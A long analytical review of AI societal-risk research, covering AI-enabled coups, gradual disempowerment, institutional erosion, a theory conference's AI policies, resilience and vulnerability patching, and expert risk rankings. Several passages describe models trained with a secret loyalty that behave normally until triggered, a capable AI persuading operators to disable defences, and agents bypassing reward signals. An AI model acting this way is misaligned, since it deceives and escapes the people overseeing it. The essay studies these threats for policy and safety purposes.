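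Other researchers worry about people who seize power on purpose. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how the head of an AI company, a head of state or a military official might do it. Plotters have always needed other people's cooperation, as the Moscow plotters found out, and AI could replace the people who might refuse. Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make this easier. A leader could openly build an AI workforce loyal to one person. Someone could train a secret loyalty into models that the army or the civil service later adopted. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattack or weapons design.

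The coup and the gradual decline both happen because rulers stop needing human cooperation. Laws and safeguards can target the people who carry out a coup, but nobody could prosecute several million employers for contributing to the decline by each buying a useful product.

### What a capability threshold could detect

Of the three dangers, a coup is the one that capability thresholds could best detect, though only in part. Developers already test whether models can carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research, and a plotter would want both abilities. Those tests would show what a model could do, but not who was allowed to use it. They also wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty, because a model with one could behave normally until the right person gave an order. To find a secret loyalty, auditors would have to inspect how the company trained the model, and probably the model's internal workings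 as well. Frontier AI researchers are hardest to replace in this part of the subject, because outsiders can't make these inspections without the developers' cooperation.

Thresholds could detect some of the causes of the accumulating damage Kasirzadeh describes. A biology threshold applies to a model that helps people design pathogens, whether the result is one large disaster or one of many smaller ones. But it only helps us estimate the chance of a shock, not the chance of recovery.

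Capability thresholds are least useful against gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about this risk doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability. A test can show that a model could do an official's job, but it can't show whether a ministry has given it the job. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 paper, likewise says that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control comes after a model is developed, when people decide how to use it.

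Usage data could fill some of the gap. Anthropic asks whether AI makes surveillance cheaper, more effective or both, and whether anyone could build tools to observe when people use AI for repression. A company might notice a police force asking its model to summarise thousands of private messages a day, but it would not see this if the force ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

### Courts, universities and the press

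In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, focus on what happens inside an institution that uses AI. They argue that courts, universities and newspapers work because the people in them acquire expertise, take responsibility for decisions and challenge each other. They say AI erodes this expertise, cuts decisions short and isolates people from their colleagues.

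Judges who write an opinion from scratch sometimes find that the reasoning won't hold, and change the ruling. They may never discover the flaw if they polish a fluent draft from a model instead. Something similar could happen to a young reporter who checks a story with a chatbot rather than arguing about it with an editor. Nobody has misused the technology in either case. Hendrix (2026) makes the same point in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, while introducing an interview with two professors.

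Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", which is stronger than their argument supports. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), their closing warning is about what happens "without rules" to limit the spread of AI. Courts and universities regularly write their own rules. A court could, for instance, require judges to reach a provisional decision before they see an AI-generated draft, and if that worked, the destruction they predict would not be inevitable. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus, who admires the paper, wanted "Generative" in its title because the critique fits current approaches to AI but not every possible one.

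It is also hard to tell whether AI is causing institutions to decline. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes in its discussion of the paper that polls have shown trust in institutions falling year after year. To attribute lower trust in courts to AI, a study would have to show that trust fell faster after the courts adopted it than before. An institution can also change a great deal without disappearing. Munger, in *Saving Academics from Themselves*, expects the university to survive AI, though perhaps in a form that people won't like.

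### Peer review at a theory conference

Scientific peer review is one institution for which some counts are available. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where a committee of researchers reads the submissions and chooses which to accept. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the most important conferences in its field, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings.

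For 2027 the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600, and perhaps many more if it did nothing. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, it says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems. Such authors probably couldn't explain their results or answer basic questions about them, which defeats much of the purpose of a meeting. The committee therefore changed several rules at once:

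- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors must be human, give their names and post their papers publicly.
- Each paper needs a video, usually 20 to 30 minutes long, in which an author explains it.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but must disclose how.

STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, above the top of the forecast even with the cap. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 committee members, compared with about eight each if there were 800. Outside reviewers share the reading, but someone has to find them and weigh their opinions. The number still under review may be smaller, because under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, any paper without a video by 16 November counts as withdrawn.

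The count shows that the committee's workload roughly doubled in a year. It doesn't show how many authors used AI, whether reviewers made more mistakes, or whether the papers were worse. A researcher who used to prove two good theorems a year and now proves four has added to human knowledge as well as to the committee's work.

AI is still the most likely cause of the increase. Submissions rose by 50% at SODA, a conference on algorithms, and by 66% at ITCS, another theory conference. At ICLR, a machine learning conference, they went from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years. A cause specific to STOC wouldn't explain those figures, although growth in the number of researchers and in resubmissions of papers rejected elsewhere might explain part of them.

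The committee calls its new rules experiments and plans to learn which ones work. That will be difficult, because it introduced them together and applied them to everyone. If the papers at the 2027 meeting are excellent, it won't know whether the cap, the videos or the loss of anonymity was responsible. It could learn more by giving the reviewers of a random half of the papers access to the videos and checking whether those reviewers catch more errors. The disclosure rule will at least let anyone compare papers whose authors report using AI with papers whose authors don't, to the extent that authors are honest.

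This case fits Jedlička's view better than Hartzog and Silbey's. An institution noticed a threat to its expertise, argued about it and adopted new rules before the next round of submissions. But STOC is small and governs itself, and its members know what a good paper looks like. Changing several rules in a year would be much harder for a national court system. The response also partly fits Kulveit and colleagues' account. AI helped to create more papers than people can comfortably read, and the committee now lets reviewers use AI to get through them. STOC expects people to keep making the final judgements, but they are under pressure to read less of each paper themselves.

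### Indicators that move too late

Kulveit and colleagues want measurements of how much influence people still have. The table lists some they suggest, with a harmless reason why each might change.

| Indicator | What else could move it |
|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital | People buy more AI services that they direct closely |
| Fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Firms change what they call a decision |
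| Share of widely consumed content that AI created | People use AI to express ideas of their own |
| Complexity of legislation | Parliaments take on more technical subjects |
| How far elections and other democratic mechanisms influence policy | A coalition government has to compromise |

They also suggest similar measures for research, and early warnings of how one system affects another, such as the part AI plays in lobbying.

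Kulveit and colleagues propose the complexity of legislation as a stand-in for whether people can understand the law. It is one of the easier indicators to test, because anyone can measure the length of a law. In a hypothetical parliament, the average bill is 20 pages long and has been growing by 2% a year. If bills start growing by 5% a year after the drafting office adopts AI, the average will be about 33 pages after ten years instead of 24.

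The average also varies for ordinary reasons, since one year may bring a huge tax bill and the next a series of short ones. If these swings are typically about 10%, the effect of AI doesn't exceed twice that until the seventh year. A statistician analysing the whole trend might spot it somewhat earlier. But by then courts, companies and citizens would have adapted to years of complicated law, and the officials who could have drafted simpler bills by hand might have retired.

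Attributing any change to AI would also be difficult. Researchers could compare parliaments that adopt AI at different times, and the divergence between countries that Jedlička expects would help. But a parliament might adopt AI *because* its bills were already getting more complicated. Longer laws also don't always mean that people understand less. A tenant with a chatbot may understand a 33-page housing law better than one without a chatbot understood the 24-page version, though the first tenant now depends on the chatbot.

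STOC's video rule suggests a more direct measure. The committee asks authors to explain their paper, rather than inferring from its length whether they understand it. A parliament could pick clauses at random from new bills and ask the responsible officials to explain, without AI, what each one does and why it is there. Independent lawyers would mark the answers. If about 400 clauses were tested each year, a fall in satisfactory answers from 80% to 70% would usually be clear within a year. If the drafting office gave AI to randomly chosen teams, researchers could also tell whether AI caused the fall.

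Officials would have an incentive to rehearse, and a good explanation of one clause doesn't prove that anyone understands how the whole law fits together. The bigger difficulty is that researchers would have to start before most drafting offices adopt AI. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether officials had understood their own bills any better without it.

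## The case for studying how society adapts and defends itself

Some researchers want many more studies of how well society is coping with AI. They assume that capable models will spread, and they study the hospitals, banks, software firms and public agencies that will have to adapt. They hope that a society can reduce the harm from an AI capability even when it can no longer stop people from getting access to it. For example, a parliament could regularly check whether officials can explain their own bills. It would then learn how well it was coping with AI, whichever model its drafters used.

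### Roads, floods and phishing

Road deaths began to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept growing and cars weren't getting slower. According to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, seatbelts and crumple zones made crashes less deadly, while speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving made them less likely.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar approach to AI. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability without changing which abilities exist or how widely they spread. Climate policy likewise includes both measures that cut emissions and measures, such as flood defences, that limit the damage from the warming that happens anyway.

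Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it, the use causes some initial harm, and further damage follows. Training a model to refuse requests and limiting who may use it both act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the last three, through what they call avoidance, defence and remedy.

Suppose criminals use a model to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can make this harder by keeping staff names and contact details off its website (avoidance). It can filter suspicious emails and require a second person to approve access to sensitive files (defence). If the criminals still get in, insurance can cover some of the loss (remedy). The company can do all this without knowing which model wrote the emails, so it avoids the attribution problem that makes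 many wider effects hard to study.

The framework also covers unintended harm. If public agencies come to rely on AI for important decisions, a government could require trials before an agency automates a role, audit the AI's decisions, and keep the power to remove a system that makes bad decisions.

Bernardi and colleagues argued that controls on models would not be enough, for three reasons. First, training gets cheaper, so more people can do it. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Second, people can remove or get around safeguards. Third, restrictions also affect legitimate users, such as a virology student whose questions resemble a terrorist's.

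They also recognized that adaptation can be slow, which is the main difficulty with their proposal. A society has to identify each risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked, a process that took decades for smoking.

### The missing quadrant

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed a general AI policy centred on resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compared AI with electricity, which barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came when factory owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines. They expected AI's economic effects to take decades too, because firms would have to build products, change how people work and satisfy regulators.

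For catastrophic risks, they preferred resilience to "nonproliferation" policies, which try to keep powerful AI in few hands. Such policies can fail suddenly, for instance if someone leaks a model's weights. Most measures they proposed, such as early warning systems and more technical expertise in government, would help whatever AI turns out to be. But they admitted that some, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

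On 10 November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give it four theses:

1. Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
2. The speed at which people and organisations change limits the pace of transformation more than progress in AI's abilities does.
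3. Institutions provide stability in a turbulent period, but they need serious reform.
4. Managing AI's risks takes a broad set of defences. Alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is only one of them, and resilience is the most neglected.

They also chart how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take bottlenecks, the things that slow its effects down. Many AI chief executives take the potential seriously but not the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues say the same of some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI because they expect little else to work. People in the opposite corner treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. STABL wants to fill the corner where people take both seriously, which it thinks few people occupy.

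In medicine, for example, clinical trials take years, so sceptics doubt the claim that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but they would go further and ask which parts of a trial could be faster without making it less safe, and how regulators would have to change.

The programme gives more weight to rapid progress than the 2025 essay did. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote then that the speed of progress in AI methods was "not directly relevant" to its impacts. But STABL's first research question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research itself.

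The best argument that resilience is neglected is about incentives, and Kapoor and Narayanan make it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. An American president can restrict a few AI companies by order, and it feels fair to put the burden on them for risks they created. But resilience needs legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools and hospitals to act. Weyl, Evans and White similarly complain in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* that spending on preparing institutions for AI is a tiny fraction of spending on making it more capable.

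This explains why governments might spend too little, but not how large the shortfall is. Societies already spend heavily on hospitals, fraud investigation and software security, and much of that spending would help against AI risks even though nobody calls it AI resilience.

### Thousands of flaws and 97 patches

Software security is a good test of the idea because the same model can help attackers and defenders. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and selected partners began using a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws, as part of Project Glasswing. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan produced 23,019 findings, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*.

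The Next Web reported that, at the time of Anthropic's first update, reviewers had validated 1,726 flaws and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical severity. Developers had patched 97. Even if all 97 were serious, developers had patched only about 9% of the confirmed serious flaws. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* says that finding flaws used to limit progress, and that the limit is now how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them.

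In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches "weird" and criticised Anthropic for refusing to release details. Timing may be part of the explanation, since the update covered only the project's first weeks and the industry usually discloses a flaw 90 days after discovery. Patching is also slow, partly because organisations such as hospitals can't take their records offline whenever a fix arrives. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that many fixes require downtime, and that security teams often have to test a patch in case it crashes their systems.

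Developers and governments can respond to such a model in two ways. They can limit access to it, which keeps the ability from attackers until someone publishes an open-weight model that is just as good. Or they can help organisations to patch faster. A simple calculation shows how the two interact. Let N be the number of flaws the model can find, p the fraction of the remaining flaws that organisations fix each month, and L the number of months before an open-weight model catches up. Count one "flaw-month" for each flaw that stays open for a month while attackers have such a model. The total is

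N × (1 − p)^L / p

The table uses 1,000 flaws and two invented patching speeds.

| Months before open-weight models catch up | Flaw-months if organisations fix 10% a month | Flaw-months if they fix 30% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 3,333 |
| 3 | 7,290 | 1,143 |
| 6 | 5,314 | 392 |
| 12 | 2,824 | 46 |

A three-month head start for defenders removes 27% of the exposure when patching is slow and 66% when it is fast. If nobody patches, limiting access only postpones the attacks. Access limits and patching are therefore much more useful together than apart, although people often argue about them as alternatives. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues suggested combining them by having developers release models in stages, so that defenders could use the best ones to fix flaws before widely available models could exploit them.

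The head start may be short. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the frontier and publicly available abilities at "at most a few months". In early June, about two months after Schneier first wrote about Mythos Preview, Axios reported that some open-source models were already finding bugs at a similar level. (Finding a bug is easier than building an attack that uses it, so the gap for attacks may be longer.)

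Once an open-weight model matches a restricted one, attackers can get the same ability from the open model, but any school or small hospital that isn't on the approved list still can't use the better-known tool. Limits can also affect more people than they target. In 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models. According to Weyl and colleagues, the company disabled both models for every customer within hours.

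Faster patching can also help attackers, because a patch shows them where the flaw was. Axios reports that Mythos built eight working exploits when Anthropic tested it on 18 security patches for the Firefox browser. In another test, on flaws in the core of an operating system, it also built eight, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours. Releasing a fix can therefore raise the risk for anyone who waits a week to install it. In the formula, p has to count only flaws that organisations have fixed on their own machines, not every flaw with a released patch.

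Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic about defenders. They point out that automated tools have been better than people at finding certain flaws for years, that anyone could download them, and that defenders gained more because they know their own systems better. But if a defender finds 1,000 flaws and fixes 90, it benefits only from those 90 fixes. The Glasswing figures suggest that defenders will keep their advantage only if they patch much faster. There are some signs that patching is speeding up. Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly patches, and Palo Alto Networks shipped five times as many patches as usual in one release.

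The balance is different in biology, where an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can therefore screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances, whichever AI model the attacker used. But distributing a vaccine costs far more than distributing a software patch, which a company can copy to a million computers almost for free. Researchers probably have to compare access limits and adaptation separately for each danger.

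### A fourth pillar and twenty grants

Resilience has gained official support. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The meeting produced the second *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It adds societal resilience to the three main areas of the 2025 edition: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment.

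Bengio and colleagues' main reason for studying how society adapts is the growing number of incidents, which they say shows that prevention alone is not enough. They estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. They also report that new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Their research priorities include tracking how AI spreads, shared reporting of incidents, faster patching of infrastructure, and ways to identify AI agents online.

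The document does not rank resilience against the other areas, because its contributors disagreed about priorities. They also doubt that a lack of science is the main problem. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them. If the contributors are right, studying why companies and agencies ignore known remedies might do more good than searching for new ones.

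Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has set up a resilience team. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's four initial priorities: overreliance on AI in critical systems such as energy grids, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. The team chose risks that could cause serious harm and that it could realistically track. It maps where people use frontier AI, including without their employers' approval, and tests possible remedies.

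The institute also funds outside research. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced seed grants of up to £200,000 each for 20 projects, or £4 million at most. More than 300 teams had applied. One project, at the University of Nottingham, is developing ways to investigate and learn from AI incidents. Another, at the Alan Turing Institute, looks at how AI-generated disinformation could cause public disorder after a security incident. Others are closer to conventional research on models, such as studies of how AI agents cooperate in games.

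The number of applications suggests that a lack of funding limited this research more than a lack of interest did. But the institute expected results over 12 months, and the highest estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier is also 12 months. By the time a team finished studying the risks of today's best model, anyone might be able to download an equally capable one.

### What if there isn't time?

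The most serious objection is that AI may soon exceed human experts in every field, which would make adaptation too slow or irrelevant.

Adaptation could be too slow because every response takes time. Suppose dangerous new AI abilities arrive every six months and society needs two years to deal with each. Society is then always dealing with four at once. If AI speeds up its own development and the abilities arrive every two months, the number rises to twelve, with the same regulators and hospital managers as before. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) add that harmful uses of a technology are easier to find than constructive ones, because destroying is easier than building. They believe society has already lost its ability to absorb such shocks consistently.

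Earlier technologies may also be a poor guide to AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. Electric motors never helped to design better electric motors. But Weyl and colleagues mention that in June 2026 Anthropic released internal data on AI models that had begun to help build their successors.

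Studying adaptation could matter little if an AI outclassed every expert. Such an AI might find flaws that no weaker model had found, or persuade the people running a defence to switch it off. If it shared human aims, it could design better hospitals and courts than any programme started now would produce. Either way, the most important question would be whether anyone could control it, and a researcher who had spent years on patching hospital software would have been more useful working on control.

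### Bottlenecks for defenders and attackers

Kapoor and colleagues reply that intelligence is only one limit on change. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and six years to test. If AI makes discovery 100 times faster, the total falls from ten years to about six, because the trials still take six. Making discovery a million times faster would save only two more weeks. If regulators could also halve trial times, the total would fall to about three years. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes a similar argument from economists, who find that automating most tasks affects growth very differently from automating all of them.

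This is a good reason to expect AI's effects on medicine and employment to lag behind its abilities, but it is much less reassuring about attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A hospital defending itself does, because it has to test a patch and schedule downtime to install it. Bottlenecks in security therefore mostly slow the defenders, which suggests that society has less time to prepare for attacks than to adapt to job losses.

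The evidence from 2026 on how fast AI is improving is mixed. Cotra and Denain's analysis of OpenAI's models clearly showed fast improvement, but progress may be less even than their figures imply. In STABL's first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. The flood of submissions to STOC partly fits this, because a proof is easier to check than a research programme, though solving an important open problem is still a substantial task. The rejected papers date from July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so STABL's plan to repeat the tests with newer models matters more than the first result.

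AI is spreading just as unevenly. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI, and American payroll data show no mass displacement of workers. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky disagree in *Load-Bearing* (2026), saying that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If they are right, slow adoption in high-stakes settings, one of the most reassuring bottlenecks, is already weakening.

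Even someone who expects superintelligence within a few years has reason to care about resilience. Less capable models can do great damage before then, as the autumn's AI-assisted cyberattacks suggest. A hostile AI would also have to act through computers, banks and laboratories that people can make harder to abuse. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects nearly all of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning but accepts that their policies may be right, because fast progress makes it more urgent to strengthen defences. The prospect of superintelligence soon is a stronger objection to slow reforms, such as redesigning clinical trials over fifteen years, than to patching hospital computers this winter.

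Researchers could also measure part of the disagreement. For each serious software flaw that a frontier model finds, they could record how long it takes for an open-weight model to be able to exploit it, and how long it takes for nine in ten hospitals to install the fix. If hospitals take longer and the gap is widening, the people who say there is no time to adapt are right about hospitals. A government could also use these records to see whether the delay came from writing the patch, testing it or finding a night to switch the system off.

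## Expert rankings of risk and the research that exists

People who want frontier AI research to stay narrow and people who want it to be wider both tend to say that the risks they care about are severe and understudied. Parts of both claims can be checked, because some researchers have asked experts how severe each risk is and others have counted what safety researchers publish.

### What 272 experts fear

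In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

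| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

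Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations. Three are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

The order within the table means little, because the intervals overlap and the mean severities differ by at most 0.05. The table is more interesting for the different kinds of risk it includes. Developers already have thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and some other dangerous capabilities. False information and power centralisation are mostly wider effects. Power centralisation here means that AI lets rulers and owners do without other people's cooperation. "Competitive dynamics" means races that push developers to release unsafe systems, so it is more a cause of other harms than a harm in itself.

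Two risks can have the same mean severity but very different chances of catastrophe. Suppose experts give one risk a 10% chance of negligible harm, 15% minor, 20% substantial, 30% severe and 25% catastrophic. They give another a 10% chance of minor harm, 45% substantial, 35% severe and 10% catastrophic. Both average 3.45 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Something like this explains why false information scored so close to dangerous capabilities, although experts thought it much less likely to be catastrophic. The average treats every step on the scale as equal, but "substantial" harm means at most 99 casualties and catastrophic harm can mean more than a million deaths.

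The effect of mitigations is also hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations briefly, so one expert may have pictured a reporting rule and another a strict licensing system. The researchers also point out that a risk that starts at 21% can fall further than one that starts at 12%.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, environmental damage and damage to democracy. A harm counts as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. That amount is about a third of one percent of what the American economy produces in a year, which is roughly $30 trillion.

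Slow economic harm can therefore count as catastrophic, as mass death does. The hypothetical decline in junior hiring costs young people $20 billion a year and does not meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk. It would reach the $100 billion threshold if experts added up five years of losses.

The Delphi scale treats a million deaths and $100 billion in economic harm as equal, which implies a value of $100,000 per death. American regulators have usually valued preventing a death at around $10 million or more, which would make a million deaths equivalent to at least $10 trillion. OpenAI's test for severe harm treats thousands of deaths or grave injuries as comparable to hundreds of billions of dollars, or very roughly $100 million per person. Relative to deaths, the Delphi scale therefore gives economic harm about a thousand times more weight than OpenAI's test does.

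The scale, however, describes catastrophic financial loss as "Economic collapse to global economic collapse", with a range from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. Losing $100 billion, a third of one percent of American output, isn't a collapse. Experts could reasonably give unemployment a high chance of catastrophe if they went by the dollar figure, or almost none if they went by the description. The 11% for inequality and unemployment is an average of their answers, whichever reading each expert used.

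Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. During testing, they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Their result is decent evidence that experts take the chance of large economic losses from AI seriously, but it doesn't show that experts consider unemployment about as dangerous as an engineered pandemic. Separate questions about deaths and money would have made this much clearer.

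### Who answered, and what they counted twice

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, which makes sense for technical subjects, but people who specialise in a risk probably worry about it more than others do. The 12% for environmental harm comes from only 34 of the 272 experts, those who claimed expertise in it. The researchers recruited partly through a public self-nomination form. About four-fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America, and only nine people reported working at a frontier AI company.

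In one question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and picked the three that concerned them most, which avoided the problem of specialists rating their own subjects. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (chosen by 26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). Overreliance on AI came eighth here but only twentieth by severity, perhaps because the severity scale doesn't clearly cover harms such as a student no longer making friends.

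The probabilities may all be too high. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments whose participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. But those forecasts were for much worse events, such as 800 million deaths, so the difference in definitions may explain much of the gap.

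The risks also overlap. If AI helps someone make a bioweapon, that event plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so the two highest probabilities in the table may partly describe the same events. Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If each chance were exactly 10% and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

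1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If all 18 labels described a single event, the combined chance would be 10%. The researchers didn't ask for the combined chance, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the separate figures.

For most risks, the expert panel considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks on governments and developers of general-purpose AI.

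### Is safety research mostly about extinction?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to find out what safety researchers work on. They searched two academic databases for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning together with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. The search ended on 1 November 2023.

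The papers were sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails on corrupted images or mislabelled data. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers. The smallest group covered undesirable behaviour, such as agents that bypass their reward signals, and included the few papers on existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that roughly two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a practical remedy.

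This is good evidence that safety researchers don't mostly write about extinction, but weak evidence about wider effects. The search term "robust" matches many ordinary engineering papers, while a study of hiring or courts might not use any of the search terms. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers about a single application unless they offered broader lessons, so they could easily have excluded a trial in a benefits office. The search ended less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and it missed much of what AI companies publish as preprints and blog posts.

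Kasirzadeh concludes that people should treat AI safety as the newest branch of safety engineering. In aviation, early inspections developed into strict rules over decades of learning from failures, and AI could have a confidential database of near misses like aviation's. Learning from failures suits a problem like chatbots leaking personal data, which will happen many times, much better than it suits a catastrophe that happens once.

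### What companies publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found much more concentration when they looked at leading institutions. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, with at least one author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six American universities. They used keywords and an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then used a model to sort them into eight categories. The companies' papers clustered in two categories, "alignment" and "testing and evaluation". Research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

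The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for eight subjects they considered high-risk once AI is in use, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These subjects appeared in only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. When the researchers divided credit for each paper among its co-authors, they counted only six company papers on behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery. None covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

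The 4% is a share of *all* the companies' generative AI papers, most of which aren't about safety. Strauss and colleagues also report the proportion of papers on each subject that counts as safety research. Multiplying each subject's paper count by that proportion gives about 114 safety papers on the eight subjects from companies and universities together, out of about 693 counted in the same way, or roughly one in six. That is far more than 4%, but still a modest share for eight subjects that include hallucinations and auditing standards.

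The keywords also leave gaps. The search for behavioural risks used words such as "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasive", so it would miss a paper on loneliness that used none of them. The published list includes "hiring" but not "employment" or "wages". The sample excludes work done entirely at government institutes or nonprofits, and anything the companies decided not to publish.

Strauss and colleagues blame the concentration on commercial incentives and a philosophy focused on existential risk. They want outside researchers to have access to data on deployed AI. They can't test their explanation with their counts. A company might also publish little on medicine because hospitals are better placed to study it.

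### What developers report with their models

Developers also describe their tests in the reports they publish with new models. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 of these reports and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. They scored each on how much detail it gave about seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, and 3 meant enough detail for a reader to understand the results in context. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party ones 2.64.

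Some of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for third-party papers on the same seven subjects, and a paper about bias explains its bias test at length, whereas a developer's release report has to cover many other things.

Changes over time are more convincing because they compare each developer with its own earlier reporting. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early language models but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. Developers reported environmental impacts much less often after the third quarter of 2023, which suggests that they can report them when they want to. Only about 8% of first-party reports covered data and moderation work.

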